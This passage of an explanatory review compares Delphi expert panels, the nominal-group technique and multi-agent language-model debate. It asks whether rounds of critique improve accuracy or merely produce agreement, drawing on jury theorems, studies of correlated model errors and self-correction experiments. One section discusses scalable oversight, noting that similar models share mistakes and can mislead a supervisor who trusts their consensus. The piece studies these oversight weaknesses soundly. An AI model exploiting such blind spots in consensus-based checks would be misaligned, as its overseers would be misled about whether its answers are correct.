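# Do repeated rounds of multi-agent critique improve accuracy or only produce agreement?

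## How expert panels and language models revise their answers in rounds

The Delphi method, the nominal-group technique and multi-agent debate are procedures for getting one answer from several judges. Group members first answer a question separately, then learn what the others answered, and then answer again, sometimes several times. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi for panels of experts in the 1950s. The nominal-group technique followed in 1971 as a way to run meetings. Multi-agent debate dates from 2023 and uses language models, the AI systems that power chatbots, instead of people.

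Answers tend to become more alike from round to round, which the Delphi literature calls convergence. People who use these procedures usually expect the later answers to be better too, but convergence alone is not evidence of improvement, because a group can converge on a wrong answer.

### The Delphi method

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) traces the procedure to 1953, when Dalkey and his RAND colleague Olaf Helmer added repeated questioning and controlled feedback to the institute's earlier work on pooling opinions. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts", a phrase that does not distinguish a reliable answer from an agreed one.

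*Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) uses a forecast by a panel on automation to show how experts revise their answers in rounds. The organisers asked each panellist in what year a machine would be available that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The first answers ran as late as 2100. A second questionnaire reported the median and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers. Panellists could then revise their answers, but anyone whose new answer fell outside that range had to give a reason. The third questionnaire updated the figures and summarised those reasons, and anyone still outside the range had to explain why the opposing arguments had not persuaded them. The fourth circulated these criticisms and invited a last revision. The panel's final answer was the fourth-round median, 1990, with the middle half of the estimates between 1985 and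 2000.

Helmer reported that the median forecast had moved to a much earlier date and that the range had narrowed considerably, "presumably" under the influence of convincing arguments. By 2000, every date in the final range had passed, and the predicted machine did not exist.

Arguments may not have been the only reason the answers converged. Helmer observed that having to justify an outlying answer pushed people without strong convictions towards the median. The forecast came from a larger exercise with six panels, 82 respondents, and four questionnaires about two months apart, described in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). The organisers reworded some questions between rounds, and panel membership changed. For two forecasts about drugs and heredity, Gordon and Helmer suspected that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the answers.

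Dalkey listed three features of Delphi and matched each to a fault that psychologists had found in face-to-face groups. Anonymity protects the panel from dominant individuals, since the person who talks most sways a committee and Dalkey saw very little correlation between talking and knowing. Controlled feedback, in which panellists see only a summary of the previous round, reduces what he called noise, meaning talk that appears to concern the problem but serves personal or group interests. The statistical group response, usually the median of the last round, eases the pressure to conform because the group can reach an answer without everyone agreeing. Opinions can still differ widely at the end, and every member's final opinion counts towards the result.

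All three features counter pressure from other people, but the reported median can still draw answers toward it. Based on his experiments, Dalkey warned that agreement produced by convergence is a weaker sign of accuracy than agreement present from the start. Sackman (1974) was harsher in *Delphi Assessment*, also a RAND publication, judging conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

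The Delphi method spread anyway, and studies in the health sciences now typically run two or three rounds with panels of 8 to 20 people (Shang, 2023, *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*). Many aim to establish clinical guidelines or research priorities, where no answer key exists and agreement is the goal. These studies can show that a panel reached consensus, but they provide little evidence about whether rounds improve accuracy.

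### The nominal-group technique

In the nominal-group technique, people still answer privately first, but they meet in one room. Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, credit Delbecq and Van de Ven with devising the technique in 1971, partly by adapting individual brainstorming. Dunham (1998), in *Nominal Group Technique*, describes four steps. Each person silently writes down ideas. The members then take turns presenting their ideas while someone records each one. Next, the group discusses every recorded idea to clarify and evaluate it. Finally, the members vote privately on priorities, and their ratings decide the outcome.

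Dunham lists balanced participation and balanced influence among the benefits, and the steps suggest how these might arise. Because members write first, each has a position before any speaker can set the direction. Taking turns gives quiet members a chance to be heard, and a private vote lets them disagree with a forceful colleague without saying so aloud.

Boje and Murnighan adapted the procedure to numerical estimates, which makes it easier to compare with Delphi. One of their problems asked how many dollar bills weigh a pound (the answer is 490). Students sat round a table, silently wrote an estimate with one supporting fact or reason, and read their estimates out in turn while the experimenter wrote them on a blackboard. After a brief discussion they estimated again, and they repeated the cycle once more. The group's answer in each round was the mean of the individual estimates.

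The nominal-group technique brings members together face to face, which Shang notes makes anonymity nearly impossible. Shang adds that members with less standing may abandon their views in front of those with more. According to Boje and Murnighan, advocates of the technique saw personal contact as its main advantage, while advocates of Delphi saw that contact as its main drawback.

### Multi-agent debate

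Du and colleagues (2023) applied group revision to language models in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They ran several copies of one ChatGPT model, and each copy first answered the question independently. In each later round, a program gave every copy the others' responses and requested an updated answer. The most common answer after the last round became the group's answer.

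*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the process. N models each answer the same question independently. In every later round, each model receives all N answers from the previous round, including its own, and produces a new one. After T rounds, a vote selects the most frequent answer. The same vote taken over the initial answers is called the first-round vote, and any difference between the two results comes from the rounds of revision.

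The models usually share a rationale, the reasons for an answer, along with the answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten identical models for three rounds. In the second and third rounds, each model received the final answers, stated confidence and shortened rationales of its nine peers. Each team therefore processed 90 rationales in every round of revision, which is why debate takes so much more computation than asking the same models once.

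### What the two traditions share and where they differ

In both Delphi and multi-agent debate, participants answer separately, see each other's answers and revise their own, and a mechanical rule then determines the final result. The rules differ, which affects how participants revise. A panellist who estimates a year can move part of the way towards the median, but a model answering a multiple-choice question can only keep its option or switch, and the result of a vote doesn't change until enough models have switched.

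What the members know matters more. An engineer and an economist on a forecasting panel have different private knowledge, so each can learn facts from the other. Copies of one model have the same training and the same parameters, which are the numbers set by training. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, the copies differ only through random sampling, in which a language model picks its words partly by chance. Developers control the amount of chance with a setting called temperature. Bertalanič and Fortuna set it to 0.4 because at zero all ten copies would have given much the same answer and had little to debate. A copy therefore often receives reasoning from its peers that it could have produced itself if sampled again.

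Copies of one model are also likely to share mistakes. If training left the model with a false belief, most of the copies will repeat it, and a vote cannot cancel errors that fall on the same questions. Human panels also have correlated errors, though to a lesser degree. Dependence between forecasters, through common sources of information and similar education, is among the biggest challenges in combining their judgments, according to earlier work cited in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021). Some later debates between models narrow this difference by mixing models from different developers.

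### Two kinds of accuracy, and agreement

Reports on group revision often conflate three quantities. The average member's accuracy is the share of individual answers that are right. The combined answer's accuracy is measured by the share of questions on which the group's vote is right or, for numerical estimates, by the distance between the median and the truth. Agreement is how alike the answers are, for instance the share of members who give the most common one.

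Agreement can rise even when accuracy falls, as an invented example shows. Five models answer two questions. On the first, three models are right and the other two give different wrong answers. On the second, three models share one wrong answer, a fourth gives another, and only the fifth is right. The models then read each other's answers and all adopt the majority's, which makes all five right on the first question and wrong on the second.

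| Over both questions | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Average member's accuracy | 40% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement | 60% | 100% |

The average member has improved and everyone agrees, but the group's vote is no more accurate than before. Similarly, Dalkey pointed out that if every panellist simply moved to the median estimate, the spread would vanish but the median would stay the same. For the group's answer to improve, some members have to do more than adopt its current answer.

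In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, agreement within debating teams reached as much as 90.1%, but their accuracy was lower than that of simpler procedures.

Agreement also needs a careful definition, because members can express it without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had small committees of models discuss 50 opinion questions under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, depending on the make-up of the committee, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile instructions. Yet members' first and last choices matched in more than 90% of comparisons. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether debate improves accuracy, but it shows that the tone of a transcript is a poor guide to whether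 anyone changed position.

### Three comparisons

When a debate among models produces more right answers than one model alone, the gain could have several causes. The group gave many answers instead of one, a vote combined them, each model had another attempt, and each read the others' answers. Showing that the gain comes from reading the others' answers takes three comparisons.

Write A for the accuracy of one answerer, V for the first-round vote, S for a vote after self-revision (answering again without seeing anyone else's answer) and D for the vote after debate. The total gain then splits into parts:

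D − A = (V − A) + (S − V) + (D − S)

The difference V − A is the benefit of pooling independent answers, S − V is the benefit of reconsidering them, and only D − S depends on what the members learned from each other. If A, V, S and D were 70%, 78%, 79% and 80%, debate would beat a single model by ten percentage points, and the exchange would account for one of them. D − S can also be negative.

A fair test compares debate with a vote over the same number of answers. Three models that answer in three rounds write nine answers, so their debate should be compared with a vote over nine independent answers, but the first-round vote uses only three. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reports both comparisons for the debate procedure of Du and colleagues. Debate was only slightly more accurate than a vote among as many answers as there were debaters, and significantly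 less accurate than a vote among as many answers as the whole debate had generated.

The comparison should include self-revision because, as Qian points out, a model may change its answer simply from being asked again. Bertalanič and Fortuna designed their experiment around this problem. One set of models received their peers' rationales (debate). Another received the same kind of revision prompt but saw only its own previous answer (self-revision). A third read rationales about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone changes the answers. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as self-revision, for equal or lower accuracy. The design suits the question, but the result does not settle what larger or more varied teams would do, because the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and no assigned roles, and two of the three were tested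 on samples of only 100 questions per benchmark.

Boje and Murnighan had used the same kind of control with people decades earlier. Their 324 students made three rounds of estimates in nominal groups, in Delphi groups, or alone with an instruction to reflect and think of further information. Confidence rose in all three conditions, so without the students working alone, a Delphi organiser might have mistaken the effect of repetition for an effect of feedback. The nominal groups made significantly larger errors than the pooled estimates of students working alone, and the Delphi groups' errors were no smaller than those of the pooled estimates.

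### Why the question matters for supervising AI

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably check without help. In judged debate, one such method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

Qian separates debate for that purpose from debate meant to produce a better joint answer. The distinction is useful, but a supervisor may well want to rely on a joint answer too. Without an answer key, she can see whether the models agree but cannot calculate either kind of accuracy. If ten models give the same answer after three rounds, whether that should reassure her depends on how much they agreed before reading each other's answers and how often such agreement has been correct on questions with known answers.

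Whether the rounds improve accuracy matters more if developers train models on the results. Yilun Du, the 2023 work's lead author, told MIT News that the debate process could supply training data and so reduce reliance on human feedback. Later models would learn any corrections made in the rounds, but if the rounds mainly spread the majority's answer, training would reinforce the majority's mistakes, with less human feedback to catch them.

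## What a group gains before anyone exchanges answers

A group can become more accurate without any member reading another's answer. Pooling the independent first answers produces the gain V − A in the formula above, and letting each member try again alone produces S − V. Critique is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy beyond these two gains.

### Pooling numerical estimates

Suppose five people estimate a date, and the true date is later than their median estimate. The person who gave the median and the two who guessed earlier are all at least as far from the truth as the median is. If the true date is earlier, the same is true of the person who gave the median and the two who guessed later. The median is therefore at least as close to the truth as half of the members, however their answers are spread. Dalkey called it a near-tautology that taking the median is at least as good as picking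 one expert at random, when nobody can tell which expert knows more. If the truth lies within the range of the answers, the median generally beats more than half of the group. The mean's error is likewise never larger than the average of the members' errors.

These guarantees don't determine how large the gain will be. To measure it, Dalkey drew random groups of various sizes from students' answers in his experiments. The median's error fell as the groups grew, up to 29 answers, the largest size he used. The medians of separate groups also became more alike, so a larger panel's answer was easier to reproduce. A reproducible answer can still be wrong, and Dalkey pointed out that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one of its members.

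The gain from averaging depends on whether the errors fall on both sides of the truth. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, illustrate this with a true value of 100. Estimates of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is 15 off, no better on average than choosing one at random. Estimates of 110 and 80 are also off by 10 and 20, but they average to 95, which is 5 off.

### Voting between two options

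For votes, the corresponding result is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems*, an encyclopedia entry by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), treats it as the first and simplest of a family. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is right. Every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, with an odd number of voters to avoid ties, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

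Take five independent answerers who are each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

The total is 0.683, so the vote adds 8.3 percentage points although nobody has changed an answer.

By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single answerer when each answerer is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority in a group of five is right with probability 0.317, and larger groups do worse.

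Correlated errors limit the gain even when each voter is better than chance. Suppose all the voters rely on one source for 40% of questions and answer the rest independently, with a 60% chance of being right either way. The correlation between any two voters' errors is then 0.4, where 0 means independence and 1 means identical mistakes.

| Voters | Each right with probability 0.6, independent | Each right with probability 0.4, independent | Each right with probability 0.6, errors correlated at 0.4 |
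|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 65.0% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 74.8% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 82.7% |

With the common source, adding voters can't raise the group's accuracy above 84%, because on some questions the source misleads everyone.

In a working paper, also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argued that voters' independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. This could arise because people often become competent by consulting the same good evidence, so they make the same mistake when that evidence is misleading.

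### Sampling one model many times

Developers can pool a single language model's answers by asking it the same question repeatedly, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and taking the most common one. Each run starts afresh, so the samples for any one question are independent. Condorcet's arithmetic therefore applies to each question separately, using the model's chance of getting that question right. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give.

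A model's average score does not show whether voting will help. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test with two options per question because it has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the test and a 30% chance in the other. A majority vote of five samples is right 99.1% of the time on the easier half and 16.3% on the harder half. Overall accuracy is then 57.7%, lower than the 60% from asking once, and it drops to 50.9% with 25 samples.

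When a question has many possible answers, voting can work even if most attempts are wrong. If a model solves a mathematics problem correctly in only a third of its attempts, but its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will still usually get the most votes. Voting fails on such questions when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

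Replacing repeated samples from one model with answers from different models should help if the models fail on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the other, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

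Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after controlling for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure of similarity. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a vote among them will correct a smaller share of those mistakes.

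Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges (φ) was 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

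All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If they had been independent, the rate would have been roughly 0.02%. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree and took the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were worth only 1.99 independent votes on a separate test with fixed answers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated.

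Human panels seem to give more independent answers than model panels. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar contrast for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Most of the models in these two comparisons date from 2024 and 2025.

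Even in newer and larger pools, there are questions that no model answers correctly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a standard set of mathematics problems. On 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted (5.2%), all 67 were wrong. A vote can only return an answer that some model gave, so no vote among these models could have scored above 94.8% on the 330 problems. Because the count is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key would also look the same as a shared failure.

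Chen also proved that the average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all of them fail together. The invented examples above show that similar correlations can also go with opposite effects from voting. The errors of the model that is strong on half of a test and weak on the other half have a correlation of 0.375 between samples, close to the 0.4 in the table's last column, but voting lowers accuracy in the first case and raises it in the second. To find out whether a vote will help, a developer has to test the vote itself on questions with known answers.

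A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of test items, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the items, at least one model chose the right answer, but models that got an item wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, since nobody can identify that model without an answer key.

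Choosing models from different developers reduces the correlation, but that does not guarantee fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging the same true-or-false claims. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between those errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

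p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if their errors overlap completely. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers called probes to read models' judgments from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted changed little. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. This share depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation, so if a more different partner is also less accurate, its extra mistakes can outweigh the benefit of its independence.

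### Averaging a person's first and second guesses

One person can also supply more than one answer. In 2008, the psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they asked for a second, different guess either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, publicly registered their plan and then repeated the experiment with 471 students in the immediate condition and 140 in the delayed one. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better).

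| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediately | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In all four rows, the average is more accurate than either guess because the errors in a person's two guesses partly cancel out. The second guess is also less accurate than the first in every row, which is a concern for Delphi and multi-agent debate because they normally discard the first answers and combine the last ones. These results exaggerate the danger, though, because people were told to give a *different* second guess, whereas a Delphi panellist may keep a good first answer.

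Vul and Pashler found a larger benefit over the first guess after a three-week delay. Steegen and colleagues did not, so it is unclear whether waiting helps.

Herzog and Hertwig tried to make second guesses more useful. They had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events twice. For the second estimate, some students simply tried again. Others had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and give an alternative, a technique they call dialectical bootstrapping. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points for the students who simply tried again and by 4.1 points for those who argued against themselves. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's reduced it by 7.1 points.

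The benefit of arguing against oneself is disputed. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed Herzog and Hertwig's data and found that students who were not told to argue against their first answer repeated it about 20% of the time, compared with 1% for those who were. Herzog and Hertwig had scored each student by the median improvement across questions, with each repeated answer counting as zero improvement. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging the two answers, both groups had improved by 5.1 years. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real effect that a measure may reasonably reflect. They accepted that the instruction's advantage depends on the measure, and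 both sides agree that averaging two guesses helps.

Other research also supports the advantage of asking another person. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, compared repeated estimates by one person with estimates by several people. According to a university summary, *Averaging the wisdom of crowds* (2017), the average of many estimates from one person is hardly ever better than the average of two from different people. People can therefore gain from each other's answers by simply averaging them, without any discussion.

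### Time to reflect in Delphi surveys

*'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (Fish, MacLennan and colleagues, 2020) reports the reasons Delphi panellists gave for changing their answers between rounds. In three surveys meant to reach agreement on which outcomes cancer studies should measure, health professionals and patients scored the importance of each outcome from 1 to 9. Anyone whose score crossed a boundary between categories, such as "important" and "critically important", could write down why.

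The most common reason panellists gave for changing their scores between rounds was "time to reflect" (23%), followed by vicarious thinking, or thinking prompted by other people (21%). About two thirds of the vicarious-thinking responses mentioned seeing other participants' scores. More outcomes met the criteria for consensus in the second round than in the first. By the panellists' own account, group feedback was only one of several causes of the changes in their scores.

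People can misjudge why they changed their minds, and "time to reflect" is a more flattering explanation than following the crowd. The scores also had no correct values, so the surveys cannot show whether reflection made anyone more accurate.

### Self-revision in language models

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that language models often failed to improve on reasoning problems when asked to review their own answers without outside help. Some earlier successes at self-correction had relied on feedback drawn from the answer key, which a model in ordinary use does not have.

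Newer models do better, mainly where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions, then review and revise their own answers. The largest gains came on logic puzzles that require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 78.6% to 92.7% on these puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Across the five models, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

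On questions without such a check, corrections and new mistakes came closer to cancelling out. On hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its score slipped from 35.0% to 34.5%. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same changes to 10.6% and 9.3% of its answers, respectively, a gain of just over one point.

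Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with using the same amount of computation to sample new answers and take a vote. Their results show that revision can improve on a single answer, but not that it uses computation better than a second sample would. Asking for several estimates at once is not a simple substitute for asking again. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested having a model give five estimates in one response. Each estimate can influence the next, and the estimates are not separated in time as they are in some human experiments.

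Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before answering, already do some revising on their own. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight such models did after first reaching a possible answer to a mathematics problem. The next stretch of reasoning left the answer unchanged in more than 90% of cases and usually corrected a wrong answer in less than 2%. All the reasoning after the first possible answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the models' tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

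Kang and colleagues measured reflection within a single response, so a separate request to reconsider might have a different effect. Longer revision does not appear to be reliably better, at least in small models. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy beyond a certain point, in both ordinary and reasoning models. Harder questions may partly explain this, since they tend to produce both longer working and more mistakes.

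Reflection had a clearer benefit as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on worked solutions that stated the answer either once or six times, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on the more reflective solutions scored about four points higher on average. All but 0.3 points of that gain came from getting the first answer right rather than correcting it afterwards.

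## Showing people the group's numbers

The simplest form of exchange in Delphi is to send the first-round median back to the panel and ask for new estimates. In most experiments on whether this improves accuracy, participants see only numbers, such as an average or a list of the others' estimates. Without names or arguments, they can respond only to how their own estimate compares with the others'.

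### RAND's experiments with students

Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND ran eleven experiments in 1968 with paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. Groups usually had 11 to 30 members, and the standard task was 20 almanac-type questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Dalkey wanted questions that the students could not answer from memory but could estimate from other things they knew, and that had a known correct answer. After the first round, the experimenters showed the students the median and the upper and lower quartiles of the group's answers, and the students answered again.

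Estimates for the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Dalkey therefore measured most errors as ratios, so that an estimate of twice the true figure counted as just as wrong as half the true figure. In the second round, the answers moved much closer together. Individual students also became considerably more accurate, largely because those with extreme first answers moved towards the median.

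The group medians improved less. On 220 questions, the second median was more accurate than the first 89 times, the same 80 times and less accurate 51 times. About 64% of the medians that changed improved, or 40% of the medians for all the questions. Losses did not outnumber gains in any of the eleven groups that Dalkey tabulated. But the tally gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one, and Dalkey called the gain "not particularly impressive".

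Some of the gain might have come from people reconsidering their answers, so two of the experiments included a second round without feedback. The table shows how the group median changed on 20 questions.

| Second round | More accurate | Unchanged | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| First experiment, with feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Second experiment, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |

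The two groups that had gone without feedback then received it before a third round. Six medians improved and six got worse in the first experiment, while nine improved and five got worse in the second. Dalkey wrote that both groups showed definite improvement, but his figures support this only for the second. With only 20 questions per group, differences of this size could easily be chance. RAND's experiments are therefore better evidence that medians tend to improve between rounds than that feedback causes the improvement.

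### Holdouts and swingers

Dalkey wanted to know how a group's answer could improve if people mostly move towards the median, so he divided each group into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. Holdouts tended to be more accurate than swingers in the first round. Their answers also tended to be near the median, where people had less reason to change.

He explains that the group's mean always lies between the means of the holdouts and the swingers, so when the swingers move towards the group, the group's mean moves towards the holdouts' mean. If the holdouts' mean was closer to the truth than the group's, the group becomes more accurate.

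Suppose five people answer 95, 105, 110, 200 and 400. The first three keep their answers, and the last two move halfway to the median of 110.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 95, 105, 110, 200, 400 | 95, 105, 110, 155, 255 |
| Median | 110 | 110 |
| Mean | 182 | 144 |
| Error of the mean if the truth is 100 | 82 | 44 |
| Error of the mean if the truth is 300 | 118 | 156 |
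| Average member's error if the truth is 100 | 84 | 46 |
| Average member's error if the truth is 300 | 158 | 156 |

The five people behave the same way whether the truth is 100 or 300, but the mean becomes more accurate if the truth is 100 and less accurate if it is 300. Nobody could tell from the answers alone which had happened. When the truth is 300, the members' average error still falls slightly, because the person who answered 400 gains more accuracy than the person who answered 200 loses.

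Dalkey tested his explanation with geometric means, which limit the effect of very large answers. Convergence accounted for part of the improvement. But the number of questions on which the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts also rose, from 94 in the first round to 125 in the second. Convergence can explain some of this rise, although Dalkey thought it could not. If the truth lies between the group's mean and the holdouts' mean, a group moving towards its holdouts may get closer to the truth than they are.

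Dalkey had better evidence that the students were doing more than converging. Among students whose first answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. He compared this to two forces acting on each person, one pulling towards the median and the other towards the truth. The pull towards the median was much stronger. The chance that a student would change an answer rose almost linearly with the answer's distance from the median, until that distance became large. More students than expected also moved exactly to the nearest quartile, as if they were treating the reported figures as targets.

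Dalkey could not explain why people who did not know the true answer moved toward it. He suggested that they had left some relevant knowledge out of their first answers and that the second round led them to use it.

He also compared the group's error with the spread of its answers. In the first round, the average error was roughly proportional to the spread, so close agreement was a sign of accuracy. In the second round, groups with the same spread had larger errors than in the first. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred", meaning that the answers had drawn together faster than their accuracy had improved.

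To weaken the pull of the median, he proposed telling each person only what percentage of the group had given a lower answer, which would leave no figure to copy. Another possible remedy is to ask each person for a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question. When 30 students did this in an experiment, the group median improved after feedback on ten questions and got worse on one, the best result in the series. The experiment had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the three-part estimates were responsible.

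### Narrower answers without a better average

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested feedback with a more careful comparison. They divided 144 students at ETH Zurich into 12 groups. The students answered six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders registered there in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, they saw only their own last answer on two questions, the group's mean on two others, and every member's past estimates on the remaining two. The experimenters paid for accuracy in every round and offered no reward for agreeing.

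A few very high answers distorted the ordinary mean. For the murder question, the true figure was 198 and the mean of the first estimates was 838, while the geometric mean was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean as the group's answer. They reported three effects of feedback:

- The spread of the answers fell sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly.
- The truth moved away from the middle of the group's answers. With 12 answers in order, the experimenters counted how far in from both ends they could go while still enclosing the truth. The score was 6 if the truth lay between the two middle answers and 0 if it lay outside them all. Feedback lowered it by about one point.
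- The students became more confident than they did without feedback.

The group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean. Lorenz and colleagues traced this to their choice of statistic. The group's typical answer was too low on these questions and the ordinary mean was usually too high, so seeing the mean led students to raise their answers, which brought them closer to the truth. On questions where people typically guess too high, the same feedback could have made their answers less accurate.

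Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, reanalysed the data and pointed out that feedback had made the students' individual estimates more accurate. In a published response, Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, and his co-authors agreed but argued that this improvement was to be expected. They relied on an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

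average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + variance of their estimates

In the earlier example, two people estimated a true value of 100 as 110 and 80. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The mean of the estimates is 95, with a squared error of 25, and their variance is 225. If both people switch to 95, their average squared error drops from 250 to 25, but the mean is no more accurate. Whenever the spread narrows and the mean stays the same, the members become more accurate on average.

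Farrell's point matters to the group's members. Students were typically better informed at their fifth estimate than at their first, so some of their added confidence was justified. Rauhut and his co-authors were concerned with an outsider who consults the group. She sees confident experts whose answers still differ a little, and she assumes that the truth lies within that range. Feedback makes the range less likely to contain the truth, a danger they called "collective tunnel vision". An organiser can reduce this danger by reporting the spread of the first answers alongside the final result.

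Other researchers suspected that feedback can improve the group's own answer. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, found gains when students could also discuss the questions, but discussion lets people share reasons as well as numbers. An experiment on networks tested the effect of sharing numbers alone.

### Who sees whose numbers

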